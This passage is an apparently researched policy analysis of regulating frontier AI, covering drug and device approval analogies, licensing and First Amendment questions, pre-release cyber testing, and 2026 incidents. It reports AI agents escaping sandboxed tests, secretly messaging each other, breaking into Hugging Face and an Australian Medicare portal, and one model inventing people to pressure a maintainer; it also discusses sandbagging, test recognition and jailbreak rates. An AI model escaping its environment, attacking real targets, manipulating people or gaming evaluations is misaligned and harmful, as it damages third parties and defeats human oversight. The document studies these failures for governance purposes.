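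*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of largely the same devices, found a less certain link between validation and recalls. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Adjusting for other features removed most of this difference. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated risk of recall in the first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Forty-three recalls are too few to separate the effect of testing from the effect of a company being careful.

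Ren and colleagues also found that problems of use, such as people using the software in ways its maker did not expect, were among those most closely linked to recalls. Such problems are likely to be more common with general-purpose models, which lack the stated purpose and mostly trained users that these devices have.

The 510(k) route can also let weak evidence for one device support the clearance of the next. A new device need only match an existing one, which may itself have matched an older device that nobody tested on patients. By August 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices. According to the article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, researchers have tested three of them for effects on patients' health.

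### Approving updates in advance

Software makers want to improve their products after clearance, and a new application for every update would be slow, so the FDA lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make and how it will develop and test each one, and it assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled software two years later.

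For example, the plan for a program that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays might allow the maker to retrain it twice a year on images from new hospitals. Each new version would have to find at least as many cases as the last one, with no more false alarms, on a fixed set of X-rays that the maker never uses for training. The maker could not release a version under the plan if it failed this test. Making the program look for tumours as well would require a new review, because it would change the device's purpose.

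Such a plan avoids the choice between freezing a product and letting it drift through dozens of supplements. It works when the maker can say beforehand what will change and what result would be good enough. That is possible for some updates to a frontier model, such as a new filter or a small round of further training that leaves its abilities roughly unchanged, but not for a larger model trained in a new way, because its developer may not know what it can do until it is finished. There is also no record yet by which to judge these plans, and neither recall study of AI devices looked separately at products that had one.

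### What recall figures leave out

All these studies begin with products that reached the market, so they can't show how many bad products approval kept out. They do show that approval leaves many risks undiscovered, and the European comparison makes it fairly likely that weaker review leads to more problems later.

That gap makes it impossible to say how well the FDA screens drugs. Three of the 222 drugs that Downing and colleagues studied later left the market for safety reasons. If the approval requirement had stopped three other equally dangerous drugs, it would have caught half of the dangerous ones, and if it had stopped 300, it would have caught 99%. The published figures would be the same either way. Some of the stopped drugs would have failed in trials, and others would never have got that far, because a company that expects a refusal may drop a drug early without saying why.

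The harm from delay is missing as well. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, an extra year of review means 5,000 deaths from the disease that no recall database lists. These gaps weaken arguments on both sides about AI, because citing the 32% as proof that approval fails leaves out the dangerous drugs it stopped, and citing thalidomide as proof that it works leaves out the patients who waited.

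The number of recalls is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it can rise when better monitoring finds more faults.

### Licensing a frontier model like a drug

At a congressional hearing in 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", and the MONITOR Act now before Congress would require approval of advanced models. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) offers the most careful comparison. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell ask what makes drug approval possible and whether frontier AI has the same features. They do not argue that approval is good or bad for drugs.

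Approval regulation can be defined as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Each part strengthens the other. Companies test more thoroughly because a refusal is expensive, and the regulator can shape the tests because it needs the results. Drug companies also make most of their money from new products, so they have good reason to be honest with the agency that will judge the next one. That incentive should carry over well to frontier developers, which release new models every few months.

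Other conditions carry over badly. One is that every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so doctors' reports from a thousand hospitals can be added together. AI models keep changing after release, so it is hard to say when one needs a new approval, or whether an accident with one version is evidence about another. The device supplements show that the FDA has not fully solved this problem even for hardware.

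A regulator could reduce the difficulty by approving a hosted model together with its safeguards and permitted tools, and requiring a change control plan for the rest. This would not work for open-weight models, because outsiders can remove the safeguards and do not have to follow the plan.

Carpenter and Ezell give most weight to uncertainty about the harms. Drug regulators know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so there are standard measurements of liver damage and decades of statistics on how often it leads to a transplant or death. For AI, nobody has a reliable list of what could go wrong, let alone the probabilities. Testers tend to look for failures they have already imagined. The stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

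Regulators could get round this by licensing models against a few named dangers. A regulator does not need a full theory of AI risk to ask whether a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. The licence would certify much less than a drug approval does. It would be closer to a building's fire certificate, which is useful as long as nobody takes it to mean that the whole building is safe.

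The risk can also spread beyond the company that applied for approval. Few people would steal a failed drug, but a model that fails its review still works, so thieves may copy its weights, and another company can build something similar. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come earlier, before a large training run or before a data centre that stores such models begins operating. They also think international agreement matters more for AI than for medicines, because a model released in a country with weak rules can do harm anywhere.

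The last weakness is that AI development is hard to observe. The FDA knows of a new drug before human trials begin, and hospitals, insurers and research funders all see parts of the work. An AI developer can train and test a model without outsiders knowing, and may keep poor records of its tests. Even the FDA struggles to enforce duties once a drug is on sale. Five years after a group of drugs won approval in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

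This last objection has weakened somewhat since 2024. Governments now have a better idea of who is building frontier models because of the EU's notification duty, and registration in New York and Illinois will soon add to this. But they still have little way of knowing whether a company ran a test properly or left out the worst result.

### When approval could work

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval may not exist yet, but they think governments and companies could create them. The number of developers would have to stay small enough to supervise, which is likely if frontier training remains expensive. Data-centre operators could help detect unreported training runs, because these use enormous amounts of computing power. Regulators would need tests that reliably indicate catastrophic risk, and the right to check how companies run those tests. Carpenter and Ezell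 consider enforcement and the lack of such tests the greatest obstacles.

They expect governments to start with lighter rules and learn from them, as happened with American drug regulation between the 1906 law, which let officials act only after a drug was on sale, and the 1962 rule requiring proof of effectiveness. In those years scientists developed much of the statistics and pharmacology that drug reviews now depend on. Competition between countries did not drag standards down, since Europe long had easier drug approval than the United States and then moved towards the American model. Reporting duties like those now in force in the EU and California could serve the same purpose as the 1906 law, provided they produce usable evidence.

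Carpenter and Ezell admit the weakness of this plan, which is that it assumes early mistakes will be survivable. Drug law advanced partly through disasters, each small enough for society to recover and legislate. If the first serious AI accident could be a catastrophe, the gradual approach fails when it matters most. That is a reason to make an exception for a few extreme dangers, but the missing tests would still have to be developed.

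### Licensing the company instead

If a model is too hard to regulate directly, a government could regulate the company that builds it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes rules for any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change too quickly for officials to examine each one.

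Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly criticize the compute threshold. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved mainly by spending more time working through each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is getting harder to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a run that failed halfway, and legislators must decide whether that compute counts. If an existing model designs a way to train the next one with less compute, the new model could be more capable and still fall below the threshold.

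A company-wide regime also covers things that no test of a model would show, such as how a developer protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. It can begin long before release, which suits AI because developers use their models internally first.

A spending threshold would miss a small company with a dangerous model, such as a team with modest funds that starts from published weights and removes the safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that the newest dangers should appear first at the biggest developers, so supervising those companies gives everyone else some warning. They also leave room for requirements on particular models within a company-based law, and I doubt they could do without those requirements.

 

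Even after a regulator licenses a company, someone must still judge whether its next model is safe to release. Similarly, a bank supervisor who is satisfied with a bank's management may still have to decide what to do about a risky loan book. Judging the model requires the same tests that Carpenter and Ezell find missing. The state laws already combine regulation of companies with regulation of models by using both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold.

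### Would approval slow innovation for nothing?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, said that the administration was studying an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Daniel Castro replied for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He argues that AI developers work in cycles of months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. He also argues that the requirement would burden American companies without keeping similar tools from criminals, because foreign companies would keep releasing models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download. He would rather fund CAISI, the government's testing centre, and repair the insecure software that attackers exploit.

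The aircraft figure shows how slow a review can be, but a review of AI might not have to take as long. A law could set a deadline of weeks and allow the release if the regulator missed it. Reviewers would then have less time to find problems, and the FDA's record with drugs approved close to its deadline suggests they could miss some.

Castro's point about foreign models is persuasive for abilities that are already widely available, but weaker for a new ability that a developer's rivals will not match for several months. In that time, software companies could fix the flaws that the model can find. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April followed this reasoning. A delay can therefore help with the repairs Castro wants, even if it does not permanently keep the ability from criminals.

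He also warns that officials would use approval for political ends, and notes that Anthropic was in a dispute with the Department of War at the time. A government able to hold up all of a company's products would have had strong leverage in that dispute. This is the hardest of his objections to answer. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, though they would not remove the temptation. But officials have been involved in release decisions even without a licensing law. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the American review arrangements of 2026 as a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration has not published. A statute with written limits might leave less room for favouritism than such a system does.

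Castro doesn't measure the harm to innovation, and the drug and device studies can't supply that measurement. Relying on lawsuits wouldn't avoid that harm, since Galasso and Luo found that implant patents fell after a change in liability, not approval.

### Is a licence for model weights censorship?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing without official permission. Publishers don't need the government's approval to print a book, for example. If a model's weights are speech, a requirement to get a licence before publishing them would be hard to defend in court.

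In the closest precedent, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. A federal trial court agreed with him that software could be speech. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the instructions a machine runs, and that the case does not bind courts today.

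Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argue that model weights are even further from speech than object code, because no human writes them and experts can barely read them. In their view, a safety law restricts weights for what the weights do, much as a ban on fires in a dry summer applies even to protesters who want to burn an effigy. Courts would therefore ask only whether the law serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. Salib and colleagues accept that courts would strike down a law against models that criticise the government.

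An essay in Lawfare takes the other side, arguing that language models deserve the strongest protection because they are made from human expression and produce more of it. This is a better argument against rules on what a chatbot may discuss than against a rule on help with biological weapons. Much would depend on how narrowly Congress wrote the grounds for refusing a licence.

The question is still open. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, which required the censor to decide quickly, go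 to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove there that the film was unprotected. A law with these protections would resemble the revised FRONTIER Act's power to block more than MONITOR's approval requirement.

Mark and Scher expect approval rules with safeguards of this kind to survive a First Amendment challenge. They see a greater risk in administrative law. Congress would have to grant the power clearly, because courts no longer let agencies find large new powers in old statutes, and the normal process for writing regulations may be too slow for AI. Disclosure laws are an alternative to licensing, but Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that forcing companies to publish information may also violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test.

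Open-weight models are the hardest case for any licensing law. Nobody can recall published weights, so any review has to happen before publication, but publishing weights is also the act that looks most like speech. A licence for hosted access would be easier to defend in court, though the government needs it less because hosted access can be withdrawn after release.

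## What testing before release can show

A drug-style licence, the model report that the EU's Code requires and a developer's decision to launch all depend on tests of the model. Testers can now measure some abilities well, especially the ability to attack computer networks, but they are much less able to predict how a model will behave after release.

### How an evaluation works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before the model's launch. The test is a good example of how evaluators work.

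Testers start by choosing a risk and describing how it could lead to harm. In one case, the risk was that someone might tell a model to break into a company's network and the model would carry out the attack without further help.

The next step is to build a task that stands in for the harm. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. The one it used in November, called Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and security software on each computer. The model started on a machine connected to this network, with no password for it. To succeed, it had to recover a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the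 research systems. Designers of AISI's earlier ranges had planted a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted path.

Evaluators then try to get the best performance they can from the model, a process they call elicitation. A model can fail because the task is beyond it, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse such requests, gave it a computer of the kind professional hackers use, and let it work for hours without help. According to OpenAI, AISI has also allowed internet access in some other tests, so that models could find their own tools as a real attacker would. Such realism has risks. In July, a model in an AISI test attacked a real software project.

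Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra recovered the password data in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time was 15.4 hours and the median cost was $168. Twelve runs are a small sample, but a model with a 75% success rate would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding in all of them.

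Testers check a model's safeguards separately, by writing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its refusals) and counting how many work. On its own set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give the attacker a 59% chance of at least one success. The real chance may be lower, because failed jailbreaks tend to fail for the same reasons and OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

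Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand. OpenAI's highest level for cyber ability is "Critical". In the April 2025 version of its framework, one way for a model to reach that level was to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI said its results supported the rating.

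OpenAI still released the model, with safeguards on. Once a model has crossed a threshold like this, the safety of the release depends on whether the safeguards hold. AISI's result cannot show whether they do, because AISI had turned them off.

The range was also easier to break into than a real company's network. Nobody was defending it, one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router let the model pass off its connections as internal and skip the first stage of the break-in. On the other hand, AISI gave the model no human partner, and a skilled one might have improved its results. The test therefore shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network that nobody is watching, but not how often it would beat a company with a security team.

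### Eight months of network attacks

AISI has published results from several ranges since April, which makes it possible to see how fast the answers change.

The first range, "The Last Ones", is a company network with about 20 machines and weak defences. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

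Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office computers before it reached the industrial part, so the failure revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

| Results published | Model | The Last Ones (weak defences) | Cooling Tower (industrial) | Zero Energy (hardened) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
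| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Failed | Not yet built |
| By early June | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No success | Not yet built |
| By early June | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Not yet built |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Failed every attempt |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

The spring results come partly from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on the newer version. The newer version's improvement on The Last Ones, from three successes to six, could be luck. Two identical models, each with a 45% success rate, would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts each about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, since no earlier model had managed it. It also shows that a test result can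 go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models, because GPT-5.5 came from a different developer. The security company Irregular saw a similar jump in the autumn. It gave two OpenAI models 226 challenges based on real systems, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34.

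In April, AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems, because its test ranges lacked active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then set out to build harder ranges. One of these, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tried them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

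If the Zero Energy test had been ready in the summer, when GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's newest model, a tester could have correctly reported that the model could not break into a hardened network. By the autumn, that finding would have been a poor guide to what the best models could do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the change since April as a rapid advance.

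A finding about one version of a model holds for longer than a finding about the best models of the day, but it can also weaken. In April, AISI stopped each run after 100 million tokens, while Mythos Preview's scores were still rising. An attacker with a bigger budget might have done better with the same model, so scores like these are best read as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so the 30 days that American officials may get under a voluntary framework would be enough to run an existing range, but not to build a new one after a model has solved the old one. If a law set a fixed period for review, the regulator would have to keep developing harder tests before it knew which models would need them.

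The results were useful even though they did not stop a release. On the day AISI published them, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. Companies can act on such a warning even if no regulator has power over the model.

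### Instructions, tools and further training

A test result describes a model together with the instructions and tools it had during the test. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that AISI found misbehaviour in 12% of samples from GPT-6 Astra in one set of tests, and that adding a single instruction cut this to 0.4%. A tester who had included that instruction from the start and looked at 100 samples would have had only a one-in-three chance of seeing any misbehaviour. A customer who left the instruction out might see it in about one task in eight, if the tasks were similar.

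Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that this problem is inherent in general-purpose AI. Testing an older, single-purpose model is fairly simple. To test a model that predicts which borrowers will repay their loans, for example, the tester sets aside some past loans, uses the model to predict their outcomes, and counts the mistakes. The tester knows what the model is for and which inputs it will receive, and another tester can repeat the test.

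A general-purpose model has no specific task to be tested against. Testers instead measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and hope that the scores carry over to real work. Wang and colleagues think the link between the two is often quite weak. Other companies then change the model's instructions or train it further, with effects that are hard to predict.

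Wang and colleagues' main objection is that much of the harm comes from how a model and its setting combine. Tests of OpenAI's model by itself could not have shown that a toymaker would put it in a teddy bear for small children. A developer also can't measure how unfairly a recruitment tool will treat women before another company has built the tool and trained it on old applications. They therefore criticise California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm. They think regulators should generally look at uses and consequences.

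This argument is persuasive for toys and recruitment but less so for network attacks. Zero Energy did not depend on knowing which business would use GPT-6.2 Astra, or for what. The attacker's goal was clear, and an attacker would choose the setting that made the model most dangerous, as testers also try to do during elicitation. Wang and colleagues allow for such cases. They accept rules based on a model's technical properties when the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, provided that rules on use would be impractical and the benefits outweigh the harms.

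Testers can allow for some later changes to a model by making them before release. They can remove its safeguards, give it good tools and train it further for the dangerous task, though they can't test it with tools that don't exist yet. These tests matter most for open-weight models, because outsiders can make all of these changes themselves.

### Models that show signs of knowing they are being tested

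Unlike a toaster, an AI model may behave differently in a laboratory than in ordinary use. Developers sometimes find signs, for example in a model's written reasoning, that it has recognised a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document that accompanied the model's launch in November 2026, recorded more such signs than for the previous model.

Test results can be distorted if a model detects that it is being tested. The model might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it might do worse on purpose at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging.

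Neither problem casts much doubt on the Zero Energy result, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the network was real. Reassuring results are harder to trust. If a model refuses to sabotage its developer's code in a hundred obviously artificial tests, it may have no tendency to do so, or it may have recognised the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. It also found that test results do not reliably predict a model's risks or usefulness in practice.

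More realistic tests would help, though AISI's experience in July suggests that they must not give a model access to real targets. Researchers can also train a model to misbehave secretly and then see whether their usual tests catch it. This would measure how well the tests detect misbehaviour, at least of the kinds the researchers thought of.

### What would be enough to rule a risk out?

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed published attempts to show that a risk is low. It covers the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might do catastrophic damage. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that shows up everywhere without Anthropic having noticed. It judges that if a model did have such misalignment, its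 safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Since the last of these claims is fairly weak, much depends on the earlier ones. Anthropic says those could be wrong too, because the models may have more hidden ability or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They wrote that the evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that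 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples missing from the public version of the report also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything. The veto seems unlikely to have softened the review much, since the reviewers were willing to publish such criticism under those terms, but a reader can't be sure.

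Their reasoning suggests judging any claim that a model is safe to release by the kind of evidence behind it. Evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous is relatively strong, provided the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out. Once the model learns to do it, the developer has to show instead that the model won't use the ability, or that someone would stop it in time, and the methods for showing either are much weaker.

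Anthropic has already had this problem with another risk, that AI could speed up research so much that people lose track of it. By the time of its February 2026 report, its models had become too capable for its existing tests to set any upper limit on their abilities, so it judged the risk mainly from a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

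METR had much better access for its next review, including a good deal of unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. If a law attached duties to such a threshold, two groups of experts could look at the same company and disagree about whether the duties applied.

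In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside auditors can do much until researchers settle how to measure the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests. Her objection applies less to cyber ranges, where testers can check whether a model obtained the password data.

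### Did the tests predict what happened?

The most direct way to judge a test is to compare its result with how the model later behaved in use. Researchers have done this for drugs by following each product for years after approval. Few such comparisons exist for frontier models, which developers often replace within months, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

Cyberattacks come closest. AISI reported in April that a model could attack a weakly defended company by itself. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on 3 November, officials still had not seen exploitation of software flaws rise to match the surge in flaws that companies were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

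The two statements can both be true. The second concerned attacks on well-known weaknesses, and the NCSC said that none of them was new. It blamed hacking programs written for legitimate security testing, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access. AISI's tests correctly indicated the general direction, but the attackers did not need a frontier model's ability to get through hardened defences. They had combined an ordinary model with tools from elsewhere, which a test of the newest model before its release would not have covered.

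The record on safeguards is less encouraging. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, describes a gap in Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap and then revised its earlier assessment of the risk. This is a single case, but it shows that a safeguard can pass a developer's checks and still have a serious gap.

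Developers also learn things from a model's use that they could not learn from any laboratory test. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, Anthropic, 2026) draws on a year of investigations into how real attackers misused AI and sorts their methods using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Before release, testers can only guess which attackers will use a model and what they will ask for. A company that hosts its model can find out by monitoring how it is used, while the publisher of an open-weight model mostly can't.

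METR (2026) considers assessing a whole company for misalignment at regular intervals much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. Regular assessments can cover models in internal use and changes in monitoring, and they don't have to be finished before a launch. This is a practical reason to regulate the company as well as the model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

### Which risks can be checked before release?

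Testing before release works best for dangers that come from what a model can do, where testers can imitate the person who would misuse it. Network attacks fit this description. Help with biological weapons partly fits it, but testers have to use safe substitutes for the most dangerous steps and can't observe a complete attack. In both cases, strong performance by the model is a good reason for caution, but weak performance is reassuring only if the testers had good tools and plenty of computing power, and the model used its full abilities.

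Testers can find holes in safeguards before release, but they can't show that none remain. A developer should expect people to find more and will need to keep fixing them, which is possible with a hosted model.

Misalignment is even harder to test for, because tests can reveal bad behaviour but can't yet rule it out. Checks have to begin before a model is used internally, and monitoring has to continue during that use.

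Oversight before release still works for harms that depend on a particular product, but the testing has to happen before the product's release rather than the model's. A company that builds a recruitment tool can compare how it ranks men and women before selling it, even though the model's developer could not. A toymaker can likewise hold long conversations with its talking bear.

Slow effects on users appear only once a model is in use. So do very rare failures, because tests cover too few conversations to catch them, just as drug trials include too few patients to catch rare side effects. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations would probably miss it, but at 100 million conversations a day it would happen about 1,000 times a day.

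The economic argument depends on the share of seriously flawed models that a month of testing would catch, and none of this evidence measures that share. AISI's ranges measure one ability very well, but a count of successful break-ins does not show how many other flaws the testers missed.

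## Incidents in testing, internal use and public use

Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened before release or apart from it, while companies and a government institute were testing models. Release triggers most legal duties, so it matters where each model was when the incident happened and how long it took anyone to notice.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which act on a computer without a person directing each step. The agents escaped the test environments, which should have had no internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

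OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, also took part. The agents were looking for answers to the test. Agents that should have been working separately had found a way to exchange messages, and some adopted goals that others had suggested, while a few refused to join in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

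The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including login details for one of its security monitoring tools. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion became public. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. In early July, after an outage, security staff closed some of the gaps and let testing resume, but those leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its models on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

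OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that protect its customers so that it could measure what the models could do. When it repeated the tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software around the model, attempts to compromise its infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. Still, the model seems to have been much more dangerous inside the company than it would have been as a product.

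### A government test of Claude Mythos 5

A similar incident happened later that month at UK AISI, which gave seven models a simulated network to attack in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

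Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and messages that an earlier one had left online. The test's design also contributed, because AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and an error in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means.

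AISI could not tell how far the model understood that its targets were real. A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), repeated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. This weakens the explanation that the model simply mistook the real world for an exercise.

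Unlike OpenAI's unreleased research model, Mythos 5 was available to some users. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that Anthropic offered it by invitation through Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Those users got it without the filters built into Fable 5, the version on general sale. AISI stresses that nobody could buy the exact configuration it tested, but the test differed less from real use for Mythos 5 than it would for a consumer chatbot.

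### The Medicare portal

In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models breached an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and copied public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

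The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after searching through billions of old training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address where the public can report security problems. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. The government made the breach public later that month (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

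The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of the breach, and at least 29 more passed before the email. Reporting deadlines like those in Europe and the American states could have shortened the delay after OpenAI knew to a few days or weeks, but only better monitoring could have helped it discover the breach sooner.

### Cases that companies found by looking back

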